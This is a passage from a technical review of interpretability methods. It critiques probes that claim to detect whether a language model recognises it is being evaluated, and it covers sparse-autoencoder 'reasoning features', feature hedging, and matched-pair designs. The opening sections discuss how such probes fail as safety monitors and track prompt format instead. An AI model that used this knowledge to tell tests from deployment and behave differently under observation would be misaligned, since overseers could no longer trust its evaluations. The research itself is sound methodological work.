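The casual evaluation cell is the least convincing of the four. The opening line of a conversation normally contains no question to answer and no sign of a test, so only its source makes it an "evaluation". The standard probe labels 0% of these lines as evaluation, which is arguably correct. The paired probe labels 100% of them as evaluation, which suggests that it learned to recognise MuTual, perhaps partly by length. Devbunova describes this cell as an approximation.

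The study includes evaluation prompts from new sources, which could help separate the two explanations. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment prompts. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors, but it also means that the paired probe failed to generalize to new evaluation data. The evidence isn't decisive, because many prompts in these benchmarks are harmful requests that a real user might send.

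Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, accept that the paired design recovers a genuine context signal, which is more than the evidence supports. There is much stronger support for the negative result, that the standard probe follows format and that its accuracy on the usual contrast is poor evidence of evaluation awareness. This result concerns the probe, not the model. A model could reasonably take a request recast as a four-option question for a test, because it looks like one. Devbunova does not claim that models lack a representation of evaluation.

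A better design would put the same task into both contexts. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a similar approach. The UK's AI Security Institute summarised tasks from records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant, and reran them in its evaluation software. The original and the rerun share a task but differ in environment, so they make a reasonable target pair, apart from whatever the summary changed. The institute used the data to study whether models can tell evaluation from deployment when prompted, but a researcher could also measure a probe's response to the same data.

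### A probe built from 16 pairs

Researchers can also use matching earlier, when they build the probe. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, but one has deployment wording, such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other has evaluation wording, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer, Heidari and colleagues subtracted the model's activity on the evaluation version from its activity on the deployment version, averaged the differences over the 16 pairs, and scaled the result to length 1. A prompt's score is its activity projected onto this direction, so a higher score means the activity is more deployment-like.

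They then tested whether the score separated 100 user prompts from WildChat, another collection of chatbot conversations, from 100 prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. They repeated this with ten different samples. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters.

The direction was built from matched pairs but tested on unmatched prompts from WildChat and MASK, which differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that a direction built this way is unlikely to depend mainly on such surface features. This is plausible, but an AUROC of 0.7 requires a gap of only about 0.74 standard deviations between the two groups, if their scores are normally distributed with equal spread. A direction that responds only slightly to format could produce that gap if the groups differ enough in format.

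Devbunova trained the standard probe on unmatched prompts and tested it on a crossed design, while Heidari and colleagues derived a direction from 16 matched pairs and tested it on unmatched prompts. Scoring the prompts in Devbunova's four cells with the 16-pair direction would combine matched training pairs with a crossed test. If the direction tracks context, the user prompts should score about the same after DeepSeek-V3 rewrites them as benchmark questions.

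The direction's sign was also sometimes wrong. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the benchmark prompts scored as more deployment-like than the user prompts. In Nemotron3-49B, scores averaged over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. A threshold chosen on two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, had the wrong sign on MASK. Heidari and colleagues call the separation real but say its sign depends on the benchmark. However, a direction that encodes evaluation should give all three benchmarks the same sign relative to user prompts. The reversal suggests that, in this model at least, much of the separation comes from some other property that differs between the benchmarks.

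The 16 pairs also don't control for the words that differ within each pair. A direction might respond to any mention of an evaluator, whether or not the model is being evaluated. A control pair could compare "You are editing an article about an AI evaluator" with "You are editing an article about a real user". The activation along the direction should differ little between these prompts if the direction encodes evaluation awareness, but a lot if it encodes the word "evaluator".

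For a feature chosen in advance, 16 pairs are enough to detect a strong response but too few to show that a response is absent. The mean signed difference of f on 16 exactly matched target pairs would have a standard error of 0.18, so the true value of 1 is more than five standard errors from zero. On 16 control pairs, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 0.31 on either side of the mean, so even a mean of exactly zero would not establish equivalence within the margin of 0.2.

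Here, however, the pairs define the direction instead of testing an existing one. Suppose the difference in activity within each pair is the sum of a part common to all pairs and an equally large part specific to that pair. Averaging 16 pairs divides the squared size of the specific part by 16. The result has a cosine of 0.97 with the common part, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. So 16 pairs can define a direction quite precisely, but averaging also preserves any accidental difference that the pairs share, such as a phrase that recurs in every evaluation version.

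Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to compute it. He paired six evaluation wordings with six deployment wordings, put each of the 36 pairs around identical task text, and computed a direction for each pair in ten models. Directions built from the same wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, and a single task was nearly enough to recover the direction. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37.

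Some of that 0.37 comes from combinations that share one of their two wordings. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all combinations, 40% to the evaluation wording and 32% to the deployment wording. Two directions that share neither wording should therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27.

The usefulness of the 16 pairs therefore depends on how many different wordings they contain. If the wordings in Noël's study are typical, a direction averaged over 16 entirely different pairs of wordings would have a cosine of about 0.93 with the common part, compared with 0.77 for four pairs and 0.52 for one. Some researchers use very few pairs. The ten probes in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) include one built from these 16 pairs, one from four of them, and one from a single pair published by Anthropic.

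The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated evaluation from deployment prompts in an existing dataset, then correlated the scores with model size across four models. The correlation was positive for 21 combinations of wordings and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. He estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings. This estimate is a rough guide at best because it is based on only four models and a generous assumption about how much they differ.

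Noël also examined the dataset used for scoring. A simple classifier based only on which words each prompt contained separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, so matching prompts on length would have left nearly all of the surface differences in place.

His main control works for any probe built from pairs. He kept the pairs but chose at random which member of each counted as the evaluation version, then computed the direction as before. This removes the direction's meaning but leaves the rest of its construction unchanged. For one published set of 204 pairs, directions built this way reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

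Heidari and colleagues used an easier control, completely random directions, which stayed near an AUROC of 0.5. Random directions average 0.5 by symmetry, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The useful comparison is with the spread of individual directions around 0.5, which may be wider for directions made by swapping pair members because they stay within the space of differences between real prompts.

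### Candidate features for reasoning

The second claim concerns chains of thought, the text that language models write while working through a problem. Several groups have looked for SAE features that activate more strongly on this text than on other text, and have interpreted them as reasoning features. But chains of thought also contain characteristic words like "wait", "but" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features respond to the reasoning (A) or to these words (B).

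To select candidate features in the usual way, they took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of reasoning and 1,000 from the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text, and cut each text to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation at any token in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the standardised difference in mean activation between reasoning and other text, and kept the top 100.

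The average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection. These are medium to large effects by convention, but the groups still overlap considerably. When Ma and colleagues ranked features by AUROC instead in one configuration, the top 100 averaged only 0.67.

The next step was token injection. For each candidate, they found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into texts from the Pile. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced existing words with them. They also inserted short sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually came before them. They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's d and kept the largest value from any method.

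The study counted a candidate as at least weakly token-driven if d was 0.2 or more and the rise was statistically significant. Between 45% and 90% of candidates met this standard in the main configurations. The range was 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations, which include other models and other ways of ranking features.

These percentages include small effects. With the threshold for a large effect, a d of 0.8, the range in the main configurations is still 23% to 66%. The average rise from injection reached 1.47 in one configuration, more than the average difference between reasoning and ordinary text in any configuration.

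Taking the largest effect from several methods makes a rise easier to find. So does using the highest activation in each text, because one strongly activating token is enough to raise it. Ma and colleagues compare the altered texts with the unaltered ones. Inserting three unrelated tokens would show how much of the rise comes from simply disturbing the text.

Their statistical test errs in the other direction. Each altered text is paired with its original, but they treat the two groups as independent samples and divide the difference in mean activation by the standard deviation across texts. Suppose a feature's activations vary across texts as much as those of f, with a standard deviation of 1.118, and injection raises them by 0.2 on average. Cohen's d is then 0.18, which counts as negligible. But if the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.71, the same rise over 1,000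 pairs is nearly nine standard errors from zero. Some of the features that appeared not to depend on tokens may therefore respond to them weakly but consistently.

Ma and colleagues put the remaining candidates through a search for counterexamples, using up to 20 per configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, read the texts and tokens that activated a feature most and proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of test:

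- text without reasoning that contained the proposed pattern, which counted against the feature if its activation exceeded half the highest value on the original reasoning texts
- paraphrases of the most strongly activating reasoning texts, with the meaning kept and the wording changed, which counted against the feature if its activation fell below 5% of that value

The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then classified each feature using all the evidence. It classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations, and none of the 126 from the others, as genuine reasoning features. Many seemed to respond to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal academic phrasing.

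### Target and control pairs in the reasoning study

Together, these steps fill all four cells of a crossed design:

| | Cues present | Cues absent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Original reasoning texts | Paraphrases |
| No reasoning | Texts with injected tokens, and Gemini's counterexamples | Ordinary texts from the Pile |

Token injection produces control pairs because it changes the cues in a text that contains no reasoning before or after the injection. The paraphrases also produce control pairs, but both texts in each pair contain reasoning. A feature that encodes reasoning should change little in either case.

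The study has no properly matched target pairs. Its first step compares reasoning with ordinary text, which varies the target property but lets the cues vary with it. Gemini's non-reasoning texts come closer to a match because they keep the pattern of the original reasoning texts without the reasoning, so a reasoning feature should activate much less on them. But each is a new text rather than an edit of a particular original, so topic and length can also differ.

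Injection is the strongest part of the study because it changes a few tokens, leaves the rest of each text unchanged and measures an average response. The search for counterexamples is a much stricter test because it checks whether failures exist, not how common they are. If a feature responds correctly to 90% of paraphrases and Gemini writes 50, the chance of at least three failures is 89%, so a fairly good feature would usually fail the test.

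Since no feature passed, we also don't know whether a genuine reasoning feature could. The study would be more convincing if it had included a feature known to respond to something abstract, to check that the test can produce a positive result. It would also help to have the paraphrases rated by people who didn't know the activations, because a paraphrase that loses part of the reasoning should lower the activation of a genuine reasoning feature.

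A feature can also fail to activate on a paraphrase for a technical reason. TopK SAEs keep only the largest activations at each step and set the rest to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples, from an SAE trained on the small language model GPT-2, of rare features that are kept on a text but set to zero on a paraphrase. This can happen because other features overtook them, even if their own values before the cutoff hardly changed. The problem may not apply to the SAEs that Ma and colleagues studied, but anyone repeating the test on a TopK SAE should record the values before the cutoff.

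### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up cues more readily than reasoning. Suppose the model's activity on a reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in every such text, and g is the content, which varies from text to text. The content is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to each other and to v₁, with an average squared length of 1. The numbers a and b set the strengths of the cue and the content.

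Now give the SAE one feature for each of the k directions, so that it could rebuild h perfectly if activations cost nothing. With the usual penalty of λ times the total activation, the best activation z for a direction where h has coordinate x minimises

(x − z)² + λ|z|.

For positive x, setting the derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best choice is z = 0. The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed. The penalty therefore moves large coordinates towards zero by λ/2 and sets small ones to zero.

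The cue has a single coordinate of size a, so it survives as a − λ/2 if a > λ/2. The content's coordinates have a typical size of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as the content spreads over more directions, until nearly all of them fall below λ/2. The table shows this for λ = 0.5 and a = b = 1, so the cue and the content start with equal strength.

| Directions shared by the content | Typical coordinate | Squared size of content kept | Squared size of cue kept |
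|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% | 56% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 15% | 56% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.2% | 56% |

The theorem puts a limit on the loss in general. The expected squared size of the content that survives is at most

b²√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b).

This falls exponentially as k grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, where the surviving share of the content tends to zero as the number of directions grows.

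The algebra is sound, but it shows only that sparsity favours stable components over varying ones, whether they correspond to words or to reasoning. If all reasoning texts also shared some abstract component with its own direction, the SAE would keep that component as easily as it keeps the word "wait". To predict from the theorem that SAEs will miss reasoning, one must assume that reasoning has no such component, which is close to what the experiments were supposed to test.

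The model also treats the content as formless noise, which is the hardest kind of input to represent with few features. Real reasoning probably has recurring parts, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, and an SAE could learn a feature for each. The model also leaves out training, since its directions are fixed from the start. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn. They also note that reasoning information could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a cue and reasoning. The second kind of feature would be entangled in this report's terms, and a rise after token injection cannot rule it out.

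### A feature that passed

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond directly to this work in *Beyond Token Scale*. They suspected that the problem came partly from training SAEs to reconstruct the activity at each token, which favors features that track individual words. Their alternative, Mean-Chunk, averages the model's activity over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and trains an SAE on the averages.

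They then looked for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They settled on the features and detection thresholds before testing them on rewritten passages. Some rewrites kept the reasoning but removed the verbal cues, and others did the reverse. They illustrate this with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which is backtracking without the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance", which uses the word but involves no backtracking.

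The original passage forms a control pair with a version that has the cues removed, and a target pair with a version that has the reasoning removed. The earlier study did not include the target comparison.

The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the passages without cues. The corresponding features from two SAEs trained on individual tokens detected under 5%. One of those token-level SAEs had the highest detection rate on the original reasoning passages, so a comparison on ordinary text would have favoured an SAE whose backtracking feature depended almost entirely on cues.

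These results support Ma and colleagues' claim about token-level SAEs but show that the problem isn't universal. Mean-Chunk also largely rejected passages with cues but no reasoning. That is weaker evidence than the 66%, because averaging makes a feature less sensitive to any single word. In a passage of 100 tokens, one "wait" contributes only a hundredth of the average, so a feature might not respond to it even if the feature represents nothing about reasoning. Averaging cannot explain why the feature still detects backtracking when the cues are gone.

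The feature still missed about a third of the cue-free passages, and it might well fail a search that needs to find only three bad paraphrases. Backtracking is also much narrower than reasoning in general. Passages without the usual cues still share some vocabulary, because people who change plans tend to mention obstacles. Another control pair could add only an obstacle, such as "The route is blocked until Tuesday", to a passage that has neither an obstacle nor a change of plan. If this also raised the feature's activation, the feature would at least partly encode obstacles.

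## How correlated training data mix properties within features

If a backtracking feature also responds to obstacles, it is entangled, and a test that shows this is working properly. Entangled features are probably common, since models and SAEs both learn from data in which properties occur together. But badly matched control pairs produce the same result for a feature that responds only to the target property, so the researcher has to rule out bad matching before concluding that a feature is entangled.

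### Tightening the caliper

The check is to narrow the caliper in steps and see whether the response to B shrinks towards zero. Take control pairs whose members are one standard deviation apart in length. A feature aA + bB + noise has an average signed difference on them of

b + a × (average gap in formality).

A narrower caliper shrinks the gap, so the difference approaches b. The table shows this for the formality feature f and for the entangled feature 0.5A + 0.5B + noise. The right-hand column shows f again, with pairs matched on imprecise ratings that correlate at 0.75 with true formality.

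| Caliper on formality | f | Entangled feature | f, imprecise ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With exact formality scores, f's response vanishes, while the entangled feature's response levels off at 0.5. A drop in response is easier to distinguish from chance when the calipers compared are far apart. With 1,000 candidate pairs, narrowing the caliper from 1.0 to 0.25 lowers f's average response by 0.27, or about five standard errors. Narrowing it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the average by only 0.06, or about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

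With imprecise ratings, f looks entangled even though it doesn't encode length. When two sentences have the same rating, the longer one is probably more formal than its rating. Narrowing the caliper on the ratings can't fix this, but better ratings can. If raters make independent errors, collecting about seven times as many ratings per sentence would raise the correlation with true formality to 0.95. f's response would then level off at 0.18, while the entangled feature's would fall from 0.77 to 0.59.

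A response that vanishes as the caliper narrows came from poor matching. If the response levels off instead, it could come from the feature, poor measurement, or another, unrecorded property.

### Why an SAE with too few features mixes properties

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes one way an SAE can mix properties within a feature even if the underlying model represents them separately. When properties are correlated and the SAE has fewer features than there are properties, it can reduce its reconstruction error by pointing one feature partly towards each property. Chanin et al. call this hedging.

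Their simplest case has two properties and one feature. For example, the properties could be formality and legal language, where legal language occurs only in formal texts. Each property has its own direction in the model's activity, v₁ for formality and v₂ for legal language. The directions are at right angles and have length 1. The activity h is v₁ for 30% of texts, v₁ + v₂ for 10%, and zero for the rest.

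Let the feature point in a direction w of length 1, tilted from v₁ towards v₂ by an angle θ:

w = cos θ · v₁ + sin θ · v₂.

The feature's activation is the projection of h onto w, and the SAE reconstructs h as that activation times w. The squared error is then sin²θ for a text that is only formal and 1 − sin 2θ for a legal one, so the average error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

| Tilt towards v₂ | Error on formal texts | Error on legal texts | Average error |
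|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 16.8° | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives tan 2θ = 2/3, so the best tilt is 16.8° and w is about 0.96v₁ + 0.29v₂. A pure formality feature has an average error 43% higher than this tilted one. A small enough tilt always reduces the average error here, because for small angles the extra error on formal texts grows with the square of the angle, while the error on legal texts falls in proportion to the angle.

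A matched-pair test would correctly show that this feature is entangled. Making an ordinary text formal raises the activation by 0.96, and adding legal language to a formal text raises it by another 0.29. If the frequencies were reversed, with 10% of texts only formal and 30% legal, the two increases would be 0.76 and 0.65, and calling the feature a formality feature would be quite misleading.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activity of this kind. When one property occurred in 25% of cases and the other in a fifth of those, the feature's component along the second property was about a quarter of its component along the first. The formula above predicts 0.24. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help. The second property never occurred without the first, so including it did not make the feature active more often. This mechanism differs from the one in the theorem about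 stable cues, which depended on the sparsity penalty.

When the second property could also occur alone but was still more common alongside the first, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. When the properties were negatively correlated, the feature acquired a negative component of the second property, and the penalty made no difference. An SAE with two features recovered both properties perfectly whether the correlation was positive or negative, so the correlation caused mixing only when there weren't enough features.

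The one-feature formula omits the constant terms that an SAE learns, and without them even independent properties would mix. In the trained SAE, the constant term absorbed the second property, so independent properties did not mix within the feature. The size of the constant term was 0.2, equal to the second property's probability.

Having too few features active at once can have the same effect. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model in which an average of two out of five properties were present at once, and an SAE with an average of 1.8 active features. The features tracking four of the properties acquired a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation. There was no mixing when the correlation was zero.

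### Hedging, absorption and loose matching

When formality and length are positively correlated, hedging and loose matching both make a formality feature respond positively to length, so the sign of the control response doesn't show which of them caused it.

Absorption, another known problem with SAEs, usually has the opposite effect. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that fails to activate on New York and Detroit because more specific features activate instead. In the earlier example, a formality feature might fail to activate on legal texts because a separate legal feature activates instead.

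| Cause of a response to B in a feature for A | Sign, if A and B are positively correlated | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose matching | Positive | Shrinks with a narrower caliper |
| Hedging | Positive | Shrinks in a wider SAE |
| Absorption | Negative | Grows in a wider SAE |

Absorption requires one property to occur only with the other, whereas hedging requires only that the two be correlated. A researcher who suspects hedging could train a wider SAE on the same activations, find the corresponding feature and rerun the control pairs on it.

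Chanin and colleagues used a similar idea to look for hedging in SAEs trained on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it, while also training an unextended copy on the same text. If an old feature's decoder direction contained a component of a missing feature, adding the missing feature should remove that component. They measured how much of the change in each old feature lay along the new features' directions, and subtracted the amount along 64 random directions.

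The score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell as the SAEs got wider but was still above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size they tested. In a case study, they added one feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature responded to style sheets in web pages. Of the old features, the one that lost the largest component of the new feature responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

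This is good evidence that narrower SAEs hedge more, but a score above zero is weaker evidence that the widest ones still hedge. Random directions are an easy baseline to exceed, because the directions an SAE learns all come from the same activity and may overlap more than random ones even without hedging. The work also hasn't been peer reviewed, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

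Hedging and absorption can partly cancel. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features, and the smallest group must reconstruct the activity by itself. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the smallest group is effectively a narrow SAE. In a toy example with one general property and three specific ones, Chanin and colleagues gave the smallest group's error a weight of 0.25 and got nearly perfect features. When the specific properties had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

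Even an ideal SAE might not remove the mixing, because the model may create some of it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words present in internet texts. The networks arranged words according to which ones occurred together, so that interference between words in the same text helped reconstruction instead of acting as noise. Suppose a model represents two correlated properties along directions with a cosine of 0.3. A feature that measures activity along the first direction will rise by 0.3 when the second property appears, almost exactly as much as the hedging feature did. Control pairs alone can't show whether the mixing comes from the SAE or the model.

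### Earlier results on images and probes

Researchers saw similar mixing in image models before SAEs became popular. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained variational autoencoders on sets of images. In each set, they deliberately correlated two properties, such as an object's size and the angle of view. Variational autoencoders are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They are designed on the assumption that these numbers are statistically independent.

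In the models trained on strongly correlated properties, two numbers often each encoded both properties. One followed the line along which the properties rose together, and the other measured departures from that line. In the running example, if formality and length correlate at 0.8, then (A + B)/1.90 and (A − B)/0.63 are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. A model that needs independent numbers could use these two, even though each mixes formality and length. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model with fully separated properties cannot perfectly match the distribution of correlated data.

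On target pairs one unit apart, the difference changes by 1.58 and the sum by only 0.53, even though the sum correlates much more strongly with formality (0.95 versus 0.32).

In a set of images of simple 3D scenes, the entanglement score for size and angle rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger. The median score for other pairs of properties stayed at about 0.09. The effect was much smaller in the two other sets of images, where the largest increases were from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

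Träuble and colleagues found two ways to reduce the mixing. The first, a linear regression from the two entangled numbers to the properties, lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 with only 100 labelled images. The second was to train on pairs of images that differed in one property, without labelling which property differed. Training encouraged each number to stay the same within a pair unless it encoded the difference. A number that combined size and angle would change whenever either did, so encoding size and angle separately gave a better fit.

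The models trained on pairs often separated the properties perfectly, whatever the strength of the correlation, even though the pairs preserved it. When size varied within a pair, both sizes were typical for the pair's shared angle, so stronger correlations made the differences within pairs smaller. In the running example, two formality values drawn for the same length differ by 0.68 on average, compared with 1.13 for two drawn at random.

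Probes can mix properties too, even though researchers train them on labels for a single concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that a probe may use a correlated property even when the intended one alone is enough for 100% accuracy.

The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. Suppose those examples lie at ±1 on the concept and ±0.5 on the correlated property, with matching signs. A probe that uses only the concept has a margin of 1, while a probe that gives the concept a weight of 0.89 and the correlated property a weight of 0.45 has a margin of 1.12, provided that the examples where the correlation fails lie further from the boundary. Both probes are perfectly accurate, but the second probe's score responds half as strongly to the correlated property on control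 pairs as it does to the concept on target pairs.

One of the paper's experiments used sentence length as the correlated property. A classifier had to detect sentences containing number words, and the researchers had lengthened many of these sentences. They started with a classifier that did not use length, then repeatedly trained a probe for length and removed the probe's direction from the representation. This should have left the classifier unaffected, but its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was higher.

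Stopping early caused a different problem. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's predictions had become sensitive to length by the time its accuracy began to drop. Changing a sentence's length then shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The probe's direction contained both properties, so removing it mixed length into the signal that the classifier used.

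### Four concepts in generated sentences

These results show that mixing can happen, but not how much correlation causes it in a language model. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 382,459 training sentences generated from a grammar and another 1,007 for evaluation. Each sentence had labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

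They varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1 by changing how often the two occurred together. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the feature that correlated with it most strongly and averaged these correlations into one score.

Probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9. Both probes and SpADE, a kind of SAE, were stable up to 0.5 and deteriorated above it. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences in activity between two sentences, were stable throughout. This is consistent with what Träuble and colleagues found for image models trained on pairs. In the revised version of their paper, Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best architecture, only a near-perfect correlation is a concern.

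The stability at a nominal correlation of 1 deserves some caution because the actual correlation may be lower. The paper's appendix describes a procedure that leaves sentiment evenly distributed outside science. If the four domains remain equally common, the ordinary correlation between science and positive sentiment can't exceed 0.58, even if every science sentence is positive. The training data would still contain positive sentences about other subjects, which could help separate the two properties.

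Each probe was accurate on its own concept value and near chance on the other concepts. Under its assumptions, the theorem about margins guarantees that a probe gives the correlated property some weight, but these results suggest that the weight may be small.

Other scores suggested that most SAE features tracked one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe typically stopped helping after about ten. The specificity score measures how a feature's importance for prediction is divided among the concepts. But a feature that responds to a concept can still be unimportant for predicting it if other features predict it better. The hedging feature with responses of 0.96 and 0.29 might therefore look specific to formality in an SAE that also had a good legal feature.

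Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature most correlated with each concept value, setting it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The selectivity score is the effect on the intended value divided by the total effect on values of the other concepts, ignoring signs. A score of 1 means the intended effect equals all the side effects combined. The table gives the average selectivity at training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

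| SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering usually increased the intended concept, but on average the side effects added up to more than the intended effect in every case. The totals somewhat overstate the problem because they cover seven to nine other values and count a shift between active and passive voice twice. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect was very roughly half the size of the intended effect. Some features did much better than average, with selectivity as high as 1.29.

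The correlation in the SAEs' training data doesn't seem to explain most of the side effects. Average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons. An average over all four concepts could hide a change in the one correlated pair, but most of the side effects involved concepts that the researchers had not correlated. The language models may have mixed these concepts during their own training, or steering at five times the normal maximum may disturb many things at once.

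Mueller and colleagues saw the side effects even when they steered each feature alone, so interactions between features don't explain them either. When they steered two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

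## When pairs cannot separate two properties

In the cases so far, the two properties could always vary separately, and the difficulty was finding good enough pairs. Some properties rarely vary separately, and a few never can. Even when two properties do, the researcher may measure them badly or overlook a third property.

### Too little overlap

Control pairs for length require overlap, meaning that long and short sentences of equal formality have to exist. With a correlation of 0.8, about 30% of candidate pairs fell within a caliper of 0.5 on formality. Now raise the correlation to 0.95, so that

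A = 0.95B + 0.312e.

When two sentences differ in length by one standard deviation, the gap in formality averages 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The table shows the effect of the same caliper at this and other correlations.

| Correlation of formality and length | Candidates kept | Average gap in formality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 15% | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.43 |
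| 1 | None | – |

The average gap is also the response to length that f would wrongly show. A higher correlation therefore leaves fewer pairs, and those that remain are less closely matched. At a correlation of 0.95, narrowing the caliper to 0.25 brings the average gap back to 0.09 but keeps only 5% of candidates. When the correlation is 1, the longer sentence is always more formal by exactly 1, so no useful caliper leaves any pairs.

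Regression can use the candidates that a caliper discards. With 1,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.95, regressing the signed difference on the gap in formality estimates the response to length with a standard error of 0.05, compared with about 0.10 from the 53 pairs that the 0.25 caliper keeps. But the regression estimates the response at a gap of zero, which is more than two standard deviations from the average gap. Few pairs are near zero, so the estimate depends on the response to formality being linear.

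Overlap also shrinks as the researcher matches on more properties. Suppose formal and informal sentences differ by half a standard deviation on each of several unrelated properties. The best guess at whether a sentence is formal is right 60% of the time from one property, 79% from ten and 99% from a hundred. With a hundred, almost no formal sentence has an informal counterpart. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. If every unit must keep a reasonable chance of being in either group, the difference between the groups, averaged over the properties, has to shrink as the number of properties grows.

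*A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) describes two remedies. One is trimming, which drops the region without overlap and narrows the claim to what remains. The other is to stop adjusting for properties that predict which side of a pair a text falls on but don't otherwise affect the outcome. For formality and length, writing the missing sentences is a better option. Formal sentences tend to be long out of habit, but they can also be short.

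### Properties tied together by definition

Writing new inputs doesn't help when arithmetic links the properties. Take a picture of dots, and suppose a feature's activation rises with the number of dots. If all dots are the same size,

total area = number × area of one dot.

The total area of the dots equals their number times the area per dot, so two images that match in both areas must also match in number. Going from 8 dots to 16 must double the total area, halve the area of each dot, or change both. The same holds for the area over which the dots are spread, which equals the number of dots times the space per dot.

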